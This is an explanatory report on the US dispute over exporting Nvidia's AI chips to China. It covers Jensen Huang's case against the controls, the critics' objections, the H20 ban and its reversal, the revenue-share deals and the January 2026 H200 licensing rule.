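# Nvidia and the Case Against AI Chip Export Controls on China

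## What do Nvidia and its allies argue, and which rules do they oppose?

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the chips developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls, which forbid sending certain goods abroad without its permission, to keep the most powerful of those chips out of China. Officials wanted to slow Chinese AI, especially its military uses. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, says the policy backfires because it gives the Chinese market to Huawei and so helps China become independent of American technology sooner. Huawei is a Chinese telecommunications and electronics company whose Ascend chips are the main local alternative to Nvidia's. Several officials and advisers in the Trump administration hold similar views. China hawks, meaning the officials, lawmakers and analysts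 who want tighter limits on technology sales to China, think selling the chips is riskier than restricting them.

Most of the dispute has been over two chips, the H20 and the H200. The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China. The H200 is much stronger and belongs to the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. Washington has forbidden and allowed both chips at different times, while Blackwell chips have stayed off limits to China throughout. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that by December 1, 2026, Nvidia had announced it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, although it had government approval to do so.

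### The chips and the controls

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, and training it means adjusting those numbers by doing an enormous amount of multiplication and addition. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time. Nvidia's graphics processors, which the company first made for video games, do many thousands at once. A developer who wants a more capable model, or wants to run more copies of an existing one, needs more of these chips. The total computing power available is known as compute. A chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, lets it do this quickly, and it matters most when a finished model is answering questions.

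The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad rules in October 2022. A chip bound for China needed an export license if it exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both, so the company reduced the data-exchange speed, kept the computing performance the same, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. In October 2023, BIS closed that gap by dropping the data-exchange limit, so that performance alone could trigger the license requirement, and added a test of performance relative to chip area. *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'* (Lim, 2025) points out that the controls also cover chipmaking tools. They therefore restrict what Huawei's manufacturers can buy as well as what Nvidia can sell.

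BIS calls its performance measure total processing performance. It is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (how many binary digits each number has). The H20 does about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the H200 about 989 trillion:

- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368
- H200: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- Main threshold in the 2023 rule: 4,800

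The H200 scores more than three times the limit and nearly seven times the H20. Multiplying by bit length puts different precisions on one scale. The H20 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, about 296 trillion, and 296 × 8 is again 2,368. Nvidia deliberately kept that total 32 points below the 2023 rule's lower tier, which starts at 2,400 for chips of moderate density.

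The measure ignores memory, though. The H20 moves about 4 terabytes a second to and from its memory, compared with 4.8 for the H200, so the two chips are much closer at running finished models than their scores suggest. This is why critics objected to the H20 despite its low score. *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), from the House Select Committee on China, described it as well ahead of anything Chinese firms were mass-producing, above all in high-bandwidth memory.

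Nvidia's declared policy was to design chips down to the export limits. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* quoted Huang, after the 2023 rules, as planning "a new set of products that comply with the new regulations". The same article quoted Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, as warning, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period." In April 2025 the government also required a license for the H20. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang applauds US trade moves* reported Huang as saying there was no way to degrade the product any further.

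Huang has opposed two other measures that go beyond the China thresholds. The first was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration. PC Gamer's *China is right behind us* explained that it would have sorted countries into three groups with different access to chips. Huang wanted American AI technology to spread faster. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. The second was the GAIN AI Act, a bill in Congress that would have required chipmakers to prioritize American customers over Chinese ones.

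### The argument, step by step

Huang first argues that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei instead. At a press conference in Taipei in May 2025, he said that companies cut off from Nvidia would use the "second best" option, and that "all in all, the export control was a failure" (Vaid, *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'*, 2025). Earlier that month, he made a similar point at the Milken Institute, a think tank, saying that if Nvidia leaves a market, "somebody else would step in" (Futuriom, *NVIDIA Faces Tough Challenge on China*, 2025).

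This objection to the controls works only if Huawei has enough chips to sell, and good enough ones, to replace most of what Nvidia would have sold. Otherwise buyers end up with less compute, which is the purpose of the controls. In an April 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Huang that a Huawei chip had between a third and a half of the H200's performance. "They use twice as many," Huang answered. He argued that China has so much spare electricity that it can run more chips that are each less efficient. A second, less discussed condition is that the controls must be the reason buyers switch. If Beijing would push Chinese companies towards Huawei whatever Washington did, lifting the controls would win back few customers.

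Another argument against the controls is that Huawei's sales pay for research, which improves its chips and leads to more sales. In Taipei, Huang stressed a political effect, saying the controls gave Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development". The revenue argument depends on a lack of cash being what holds Huawei back. If the obstacle is chipmaking machinery or high-bandwidth memory that other export controls keep out of China, extra sales would bring little extra progress. The political argument requires that Beijing would support its chipmakers noticeably less if Nvidia were still selling in China.

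The third step concerns programmers and is closest to Nvidia's own business. CUDA is the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips, and moving a program from CUDA to another company's chip takes work, so developers tend to stay where the tools and existing code are. "The platform that succeeds is the platform with the most developers," Huang said in the remarks that Futuriom published. In October 2025 he told an interviewer that about half the world's AI researchers are in China and that it would be a mistake not to have them build on American technology (Fortune, 2025). A month later he posted that America had to win by "racing ahead and winning developers" (quoted in Combs, 2025). The argument is that if developers in China can't use Nvidia's chips, they will build the tools that make Huawei's chips easy to use.

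For this argument to hold, switching platforms must be hard enough that developers who leave CUDA don't come back, but easy enough that Chinese developers leave in the first place. Patel doubted that switching is so hard. He noted that Anthropic runs its models on Google and Amazon chips as well as Nvidia's, and that years of selling excellent Teslas and iPhones in China did not stop Chinese rivals from taking over. "We are not a car," Huang replied, arguing that a driver can change brands tomorrow, whereas computing platforms "are hard to replace". He granted that labs do move their models between chips but said it takes a lot of work.

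The argument also extends to markets outside China. Chinese developers publish many of the best open models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download and run. If the next one runs best on Huawei's chips, a government or company in Africa or Southeast Asia that wants the model has a reason to buy Huawei's hardware. Huang raised this concern with Congress as early as May 2025. Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Warns US Lawmakers That Export Bans Are Backfiring*, citing Reuters, reported that after a closed meeting with the House Foreign Affairs Committee, a congressional source said a Chinese model "highly optimized to Huawei chips" could create worldwide demand for them. Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, released first on Huawei. This part of the argument holds only if Huawei can make more chips than China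 can absorb, the tuning matters enough that foreign buyers will accept a weaker chip for it, and engineers elsewhere cannot quickly make the same model run well on Nvidia's chips.

In the last step of the argument, America loses revenue and, with it, influence over the standards on which the world's AI runs. Huang describes AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, applications at the top, and chips and models in between, and says the United States has to win every layer. His favourite precedent is telecommunications equipment. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that, in written remarks to House committees on December 1, 2026, he warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile-network generation in which Huawei became a leading world supplier. This last step justifies selling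 chips only if hardware sales bring influence, and if that influence is worth more than the security the United States gives up when Chinese labs get more compute.

Huang and Patel's real disagreement was over that last comparison. Patel asked how Nvidia's chips could be so much better that Chinese buyers would choose them, if China would be doing exactly the same thing without them. Huang said there was no contradiction: "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." His answer is consistent, since a worse product can thrive in a market that its better rival may not enter. But if Nvidia's chips are better, Chinese labs can do more with them than without them. Huang did not really deny it. "Of course we're going to send them compute," he said. "So what?" He argued that China already has enough compute for the dangers people worry about, so more would add little.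 Patel argued that every additional chip helps train a better model or run more copies of it, including models that find holes in American software. The argument for selling is much stronger if Huang is right that more compute would add little, but that claim doesn't follow from anything he says about CUDA or Huawei.

### What Huang now concedes

The May 2025 version of the argument, that controls are a failure because they push buyers to Huawei, seems to apply to every chip, and Nvidia did try to sell Blackwell chips in China. Combs reported in November 2025 that Huang had failed to persuade the administration, and that the White House press secretary called Blackwell sales to China "not something we're interested in".

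By April 2026 he was telling Patel that "nobody's advocating all or nothing" and that America should have the best and the most chips, and have them first. ABC News reported that he went a little further in his December 1 remarks to the House committees, accepting that national security requires some boundaries on chip sales. He wrote that within those boundaries, "America is stronger when U.S. companies compete — and win".

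Two days later, the Senate Banking Committee received Huang's *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), which summarizes his view in three principles: the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology; America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country; and open models are important to America's freedom to innovate. He added that the government sets policy and Nvidia complies. The Senate statement does not mention Huawei or CUDA by name, although the House remarks had included the argument about Huawei's protected home market.

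The second principle is less significant than it may seem, partly because it is not new. In December 2025 Huang already said that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", according to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*, while opposing the GAIN AI Act, which would have written this into law. The principle also covers only the order and quantity in which buyers get chips, so Nvidia could follow it and still sell China a Blackwell chip once American buyers have moved on to Vera Rubin, the next generation. Neither the principle nor the rest of the Senate statement specifies which chips should stay barred or at what level of performance.

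The larger change is on diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. Huang used to say he was certain that Nvidia's chips were not reaching China this way, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). In the Senate statement, he wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. This matters for the argument about sales because rules that permit some chips and bar others work only to the extent that they are enforced.

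### The allies' versions

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Donald Trump's White House AI and crypto "czar", made a narrower case than Huang's. He wanted to keep Nvidia's newest chips away from China but sell it chips good enough to take business from Huawei, so that Huawei could not use a captive home market to build up scale. He also worried about third countries. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) quotes a post in which he wrote that China was exporting Huawei chips together with DeepSeek models, and that without an equally easy American offer "we will forfeit this technology race in large parts of the world". That concern is a reason to sell to Africa or the Gulf, but it is a reason to sell to China only if Huawei's strength abroad depends on its sales at home.

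Sacks is no longer the AI and crypto czar. Reuters reported on March 26, 2026 that he was leaving the post to join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a federal advisory committee. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he became its co-chair alongside Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In September, *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026) still described his role as external and advisory. The council makes recommendations, while the Commerce Department handles licenses.

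Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI policy, put the argument most bluntly in a line AI Frontiers also quoted, "Winning the AI race = market share." By that measure, a chip sold in China counts as a gain for America regardless of what the buyer does with it. Yet Krishnan himself had acknowledged, when speaking about the H20 restrictions of April 2025, "bipartisan and broad concern" about what might happen to such chips once they were physically inside China.

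The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 turned the market-share idea into policy. It called for exporting the American AI stack, a package of hardware, models, software, applications and standards, so that other countries would not adopt a rival's. The plan aimed this package at allies and partners and called for stricter enforcement of the controls that deny advanced chips to adversaries, though supporters of chip sales to China often sound as though they are applying it. The plan shares Huang's theory that customers who buy American hardware will keep relying on American technology, but that theory doesn't settle whether China should be a customer. Countries that buy the hardware also may not adopt the rest of the stack. Dean Ball, the main staff author of the executive order on exporting the stack, conceded in a passage that AI Frontiers cited that America might build data centers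 abroad that end up running Chinese models.

Rakesh Kumar, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Illinois, goes further than Huang and wants the chip controls removed altogether. In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, Kumar (2025) argued that advanced chips merely make AI cheaper, and that China can find those savings in clever algorithms, cheap power, and skill at connecting many lesser chips. In his view, the controls therefore do China little harm, while they have deprived American firms of a huge market and turned chipmaking into a matter of Chinese national pride. He also wrote that it is unclear whether American firms would ever regain their share even if the controls were lifted. If they would not, his argument gives less reason to lift the controls than to regret imposing them.

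Mark Dalton directs technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In the institute's *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits*, he said that controls give Chinese companies "an imperative" to build their own advanced chips, which over time become established in China and in the countries that buy Chinese technology. He admitted that the idea "sounds unintuitive".

Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project, also opposes the chip controls, but for reasons that conflict with Huang's. Mueller's *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* argues that AI is an information system, not a weapon, and that its development is not a race because there is no finish line. Huang told the Senate that "America must win the global AI competition," and Mueller thinks that way of talking is the source of the trouble. He compares the controls to the US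 attempt to restrict cryptography exports in the 1990s, which the government gave up under pressure from business and civil society. He also cites a $47 billion Chinese state semiconductor fund, launched in May 2024, as a sign that Beijing wants self-sufficiency, and says that cutting off willing Chinese customers helps it get there. But the fund could also suggest that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway.

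### Nvidia's stake

Nvidia stands to make a great deal of money if Huang wins the argument. In May 2025, in comments to CNBC reported by Lim, he estimated that China's AI chip market would reach about $50 billion within two or three years, and said it would be "a tremendous loss" for an American company not to serve it. That figure covers the whole market, not just Nvidia's share, but it is more than a third of Nvidia's total revenue of roughly $130 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2025. Nvidia warned in April 2025 that the H20 restrictions alone would mean a charge of about $5.5 billion, and it booked $4.5 billion for that quarter. Nvidia's stake is now much more in potential sales to China than in current ones. EconoTimes reported that H200 shipments to Chinese customers came to less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

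Critics often point to Huang's financial interest. Miessler (2026), in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, accepted Huang's point about keeping rivals reliant on American technology, but thought his "paycheck" kept him from hearing the other side. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, a commentary on LessWrong, recommended "bounded distrust" of Huang because he is plainly promoting his own business.

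It makes sense to distrust the parts of the case that rest on Huang's word. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang answered, "A ton. Millions." He has billions of dollars at stake in Huawei looking formidable, so that number needs checking against production estimates from people who do not sell chips. His financial interest also suggests he may leave out the downsides of selling. When Patel asked him directly whether more Chinese compute was a potential downside, Huang responded by describing the downside of not selling.

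But it can be true that programmers stay with the tools they know, or that an open model can pull buyers towards the chip it runs best on, no matter who profits from the claim. Kumar and Dalton make similar claims and do not work for Nvidia, though Kumar has consulted for chip companies. Dismissing arguments from interested parties would also mean dismissing a good part of the opposition to Nvidia's position. Dario Amodei, who wrote in July 2026 that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China", runs Anthropic, an AI developer that competes with Chinese labs for customers and chips. Mueller accuses labs like Anthropic of wanting protection from foreign competitors.

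## Why was the H20 banned in April 2025, and why was the ban lifted?

### A rule aimed at memory and connections

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to ship the H20 to China. On April 14, officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed this to investors on April 15 in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that American companies file to report important events. A license requirement works as a ban for as long as the Commerce Department grants no licenses, though it isn't formally one.

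The H20 was still below the 2023 performance thresholds, which BIS left unchanged. Instead, BIS used "is-informed" letters, which tell a company that a particular product needs a license and take effect without a published rule. Export Compliance Daily (2025) mentions such letters to both Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, whose MI308 chip also needed a license from then on. Nvidia's letter covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS had dropped its limit on that speed in 2023, so Nvidia had been free to reduce the H20's arithmetic speed and keep its connections fast.

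Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip fetches numbers from its memory, matters because of how a language model writes. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory again. Take a model of 70 billion numbers, each stored in 8 bits, or one byte. The model fills 70 gigabytes, and each token takes about 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per number. For a single user, the H20's limits are roughly:

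- Memory: 4,000 gigabytes a second ÷ 70 gigabytes = 57 tokens a second
- Arithmetic: 296 trillion operations a second ÷ 140 billion = 2,100 tokens a second

When the chip serves one user, reading the model from memory takes 37 times as long as the arithmetic, so most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. Nvidia had therefore weakened the part of the chip that this job uses least. An operator can serve many users with each reading of the model, and arithmetic becomes the tighter limit once there are more than about 37 of them. In training, the chip uses each number on many examples at once, so it reaches that limit much sooner.

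The government gave Nvidia a different reason for the rule, that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. In *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, Nellis and Freifeld linked that worry to the H20's fast connections, which let thousands of chips work on one problem.

The rule left Nvidia with a lot of H20 stock and parts on order. In May Nvidia (2025) reported that the charge was $4.5 billion, down from the $5.5 billion it had first announced. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter and been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. Without the rule, H20 sales would have been about $7.1 billion, some 15% of the company's revenue for the quarter. The charge and the missed sales probably overlap, since some of the chips Nvidia wrote down must have been ones it could no longer deliver. Nvidia expected to lose a further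 $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

### The July reversal

Huang spent the next three months arguing against the controls in public and in Washington, where he met Trump in July. On July 14, Nvidia announced that it would apply to sell the H20 in China again. Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025) quoted the company as saying that the government had "assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted". The government now promised to approve the sales, but it kept the April license requirement, and Reuters (2025) pointed out that officials still had to approve each license.

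Administration officials gave different reasons for lifting the ban. Sacks defended the decision as a way to take business from Huawei. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the reversal was linked to a trade deal over rare earth magnets, according to The Hill's *Democrats blast Lutnick for reversal on China, semiconductors*. China dominates the supply of these magnets, which carmakers and weapons makers need.

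The two explanations are hard to reconcile. Beijing has little reason to trade magnets for H20s if the sales hurt Huawei and help America. If it is willing to make that trade, the chips are presumably worth something to China, as the hawks argued. Both explanations could be true if Chinese AI companies wanted the chips more than Chinese industrial planners did.

Democratic Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks condemned the use of chip controls as leverage in trade talks in *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). Trading away one security control encourages the other side to ask for more.

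### The letters of July 2025

The first detailed protest came from John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). On July 18, he wrote to Lutnick that he had strongly supported the ban. He argued that the H20 should be compared with the chips Chinese companies could get at home in large numbers, rather than with Nvidia's best chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

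Moolenaar also thought the evidence already showed what China would do with the chips. He wrote that H20s had enabled DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that works through many intermediate steps before it answers and so needs a lot of the kind of computing the H20 does well. Tencent, a large Chinese internet company, had reportedly trained a model on H20s. Moolenaar thought it had almost certainly used a cluster that met the US definition of a supercomputer, which takes roughly 4,550 of the chips. The supercomputer claim is an inference from the size of the project, but it supports the concern the government had raised with Nvidia in April.

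In response to the claim that the ban would only send buyers to Huawei, he argued that Chinese firms could not match the scale of Nvidia's production, so most of the lost supply would not be replaced. He also argued that global markets were a reason for the ban, since China might use American chips to train models, give them away, and so make Chinese AI the world's standard.

Moolenaar wanted to limit sales rather than stop them all, with the limit set slightly above the best chips China could make. In August he developed this into what the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025) called a "rolling technical threshold". Nvidia could sell China chips marginally better than those China could produce at scale, while the United States would try to hold China's total AI compute to 10% of the US total. This accepts much of Sacks's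 reasoning, since Chinese firms would still have a reason to buy American chips. But the limit would depend on Huawei's progress rather than Nvidia's, and BIS would need a reliable estimate of what Chinese factories can make, which the two sides dispute.

Twenty former officials and policy experts wrote to Lutnick on July 28. They included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), the advocacy group that published the letter. They called the reversal "a strategic misstep" and wrote that the H20 was better at running models than even the H100, a much more powerful chip that China could not buy. That is right when memory speed is the limit, because the H20's memory is somewhat faster, but the H100 performs better when serving enough users at once because it can do far more calculations per second.

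They also argued that chips for China meant fewer chips for Americans. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, and making them would take components and factory capacity that Nvidia could use for Blackwell. This is a good objection to new production, but a weaker one to selling the stock that Nvidia had already written down. But Nvidia could sell even that stock elsewhere. On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the finance chief, Colette Kress, reported sales of about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

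The signatories wrote that they "fully expect" the People's Liberation Army to deploy the chips and the models that run on them. They cited China's policy of adapting civilian technology for its armed forces and a US official's statement that DeepSeek had willingly helped Chinese military and intelligence operations. They did not name a weapon or military system that used H20s. Finally, they warned that if China could get the rule relaxed, two dozen other countries that needed licenses for the same chip might try to do the same.

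### Fifteen percent

In August 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia would get its licenses and pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. AMD accepted the same terms for the MI308. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump had first asked for 20% and that he called the H20 "obsolete". That description is hard to reconcile with Sacks's defense of the sales, because an obsolete chip would not take much business from Huawei.

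Lawyers quickly saw two problems. One was that the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the chip controls, forbids the government from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Thea Kendler, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority was "murky" even if the deals were separate from the licensing process. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) argues that there was no legal authority, and cites Trump's statement that he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something" in return for the licenses. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) found no judicial decision that interprets the ban on fees.

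The other problem was the Constitution, which says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for a service, such as the use of a port, but the charge has to match the service. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a levy on export cargo that Congress had called a user fee. Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* cited this precedent. The 15% was based on the value of the sale, not BIS's cost of processing a license. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune that he did not see how anyone could call it a user fee.

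The administration's best defense on this point is that Nvidia's supplier makes the H20 in Taiwan and the chips go to China from there, so they are arguably not "exported from any State". Dong granted that some cases support this reading and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that this defense would not help with the ban on license fees, because the ban applies to the license wherever the chips come from.

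The companies that would have paid were unlikely to sue. If they won, the government could respond by refusing the licenses, as the Congressional Research Service noted when it analyzed the later 25% charge on the H200. Dong argued that competitors, or American customers who had to wait longer for chips, could sue instead.

Free traders disliked the deal because it made export permission something a company buys from the president. The Cato Institute called it "crony capitalism", and the Tax Policy Center described it as an export tax in all but name. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave them more reason to worry by presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies. Hawks objected that the payment did not reduce the danger, because if the H20 helps the Chinese military, it helps just as much after the Treasury has taken its share. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European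 Policy Analysis, added that allies would notice. The Netherlands restricts sales to China by ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest chip circuits, and Rostoum asked why Europeans should keep giving up such sales if Washington was charging for licenses. Losing those restrictions would be serious even on Huang's view, since lack of access to the machines is part of what keeps Huawei's chips behind.

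The charge also worked against the stated purpose of the sales, which was to win customers from Huawei, because Nvidia would have to give up 15% of the revenue from its sales and Huawei would not. Fortune reported that Nvidia had warned investors that a request for such a payment could help competitors "not subject to such arrangements".

### Beijing turns buyers away

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had by then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the United States could track H20s or switch them off remotely. The suspicion stemmed from bills proposed in Congress that would require such features in exported chips, partly to stop diversion. Nvidia wrote in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that China raised its questions after those proposals and that they discouraged customers. It denied that its chips had any built-in vulnerabilities. The proposals, which were meant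 to make sales to China safer, had hindered those sales, though Beijing might well have found another reason to object.

Nvidia reported that the Chinese government encouraged firms to buy from local competitors and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data center products, including those designed for China. China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, on the condition that Nvidia treat Chinese customers fairly. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulator issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against those customers by selling them degraded chips to comply with American law.

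Nvidia sold few H20s under the August licenses. In late August, Kress told investors that some Chinese customers had licenses but that Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them. She thought sales could reach $2 billion to $5 billion in the quarter to October if the political problems eased. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), she said sales that quarter were about $50 million and that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Over the fiscal year, Nvidia made about $60 million under the licenses, compared with $4.6 billion in the few months before the ban. The government never published a rule to enforce its 15% share, which would have been $9 million.

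From August, Washington allowed Chinese companies to buy the H20, but Beijing stood in the way. This complicates the claim that they turn to Huawei because Washington won't let them buy from Nvidia. Huang's side can reasonably reply that the April ban taught Beijing how suddenly America could cut off the supply. Chinese firms had bought the same chip in huge quantities until then. But the ban, the bills on tracking, the trade dispute and better Chinese chips all arrived within about a year, and the sales figures don't show how much each contributed. By January 2026, Nvidia judged that it could not make a competitive data center chip for China that both governments would approve.

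## How did Nvidia win approval to sell the H200 to China, and why did it stop?

With the H20 barely selling in the autumn of 2025, Nvidia wanted to offer Chinese customers a better chip. After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in South Korea that October, Trump said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). That left the Hopper generation, whose strongest chip was the H200.

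### Between nothing and Blackwell

Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reported that administration officials considered options ranging from no AI chips for China at all to unlimited sales that would overwhelm Huawei. Allowing H200 sales fell between the two. Blackwell chips are about 1.5 times as fast as the H200 at training models and five times as fast at running them, according to The Express Tribune's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), a Reuters story. Reuters's source said officials feared that a total ban would help Huawei, while Trump refused to allow Blackwell sales. Bloomberg's source said Trump thought the H200 carried less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance.

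These two reasons are in tension. If Huawei's systems match the H200 (the next section looks at whether they do), selling it gives China little that it lacks, but Chinese companies have little reason to buy it. If the H200 is much better, it will take business from Huawei but also give Chinese labs something they can't get at home. The argument might still hold because Nvidia's CUDA software could win customers even for a chip that was no faster. Quantity matters too. Trump's reported test resembles the rolling threshold that Moolenaar had proposed that summer, but Moolenaar counted only what China could make at scale, so a few impressive Huawei systems would not have met his threshold.

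Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the U.S. government would take a 25% cut, up from the 15% agreed for the H20. The same terms would apply to AMD and Intel. Trump wrote that Xi had "responded positively" to the plan. Huang had lobbied for months and had discussed export controls with Trump the week before. It is hard to know how much of the decision was due to Huang's arguments and how much to Trump's desire for better relations with Beijing.

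Hawks condemned the decision. Several Democratic senators called it a "colossal economic and national security failure". Eric Hirschhorn, a senior Commerce Department official under Barack Obama, said it gave up security for trade advantages. Moolenaar predicted that China would copy Nvidia's technology and then try to put the company out of business. If he is right, selling chips would keep China dependent on America for a few years at most.

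### American buyers first

Nvidia was winning in Congress too. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill their outstanding American orders before selling abroad, had passed the Senate in October as part of the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense policy bill every year, so lawmakers like to attach other measures to it. The whole bill passed 77 to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), and the chip provision was in a package of supposedly uncontroversial amendments.

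The final bill left the provision out. The White House had reportedly opposed it after Nvidia protested, according to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025). A Bloomberg columnist wrote in BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* that removing the provision had cleared the way for the H200 decision.

A month later, the administration revived much of the idea in its own rule. The office of Sen. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who wrote the GAIN AI Act, said the H200 rule incorporated the bill's core principles. However, BIS can rewrite a rule whenever the administration wants, without the act of Congress needed to change a law.

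### What the January rule requires

BIS had been reviewing applications to sell such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would normally refuse. From January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below two ceilings:

- Total processing performance: below 21,000 (the H200 scores 15,824)
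- Memory bandwidth: below 6,500 gigabytes a second (the H200 reaches 4,800)

AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, scores about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the performance ceiling to fit that chip. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds both ceilings, with a score of about 36,000 and 8,000 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The memory ceiling also addresses the weakness that the H20 had exposed in the older rules.

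A chip below the ceilings still needs a license. To get one, the exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale won't delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for Americans. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, builds the H200 and Blackwell on closely related production processes. Read literally, the capacity condition therefore seems to rule out making new H200s for China while Americans are waiting for Blackwell chips.

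The volume limit is looser. For each chip, the total processing performance a company ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers since the chip's launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could send China 500,000. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its limit would be zero, which rules out another product like the A800 or the H20.

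The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military users, including remote ones, and must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. Much of this depends on what buyers tell Nvidia and what Nvidia tells BIS, although BIS says it will routinely check.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a BIS press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, disagrees and wants to ban all sales of AI chips to China. The legal publication Lawfare quotes him as saying that no policy of selling them there can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". The list of conditions gives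 his argument some force, because a rule that relies on this many promises from the buyer is hard to enforce inside China.

### A tariff on chips that are passing through

The rule does not mention the 25%, but it offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to go to the United States and then back across the Pacific to China to qualify for case-by-case review.

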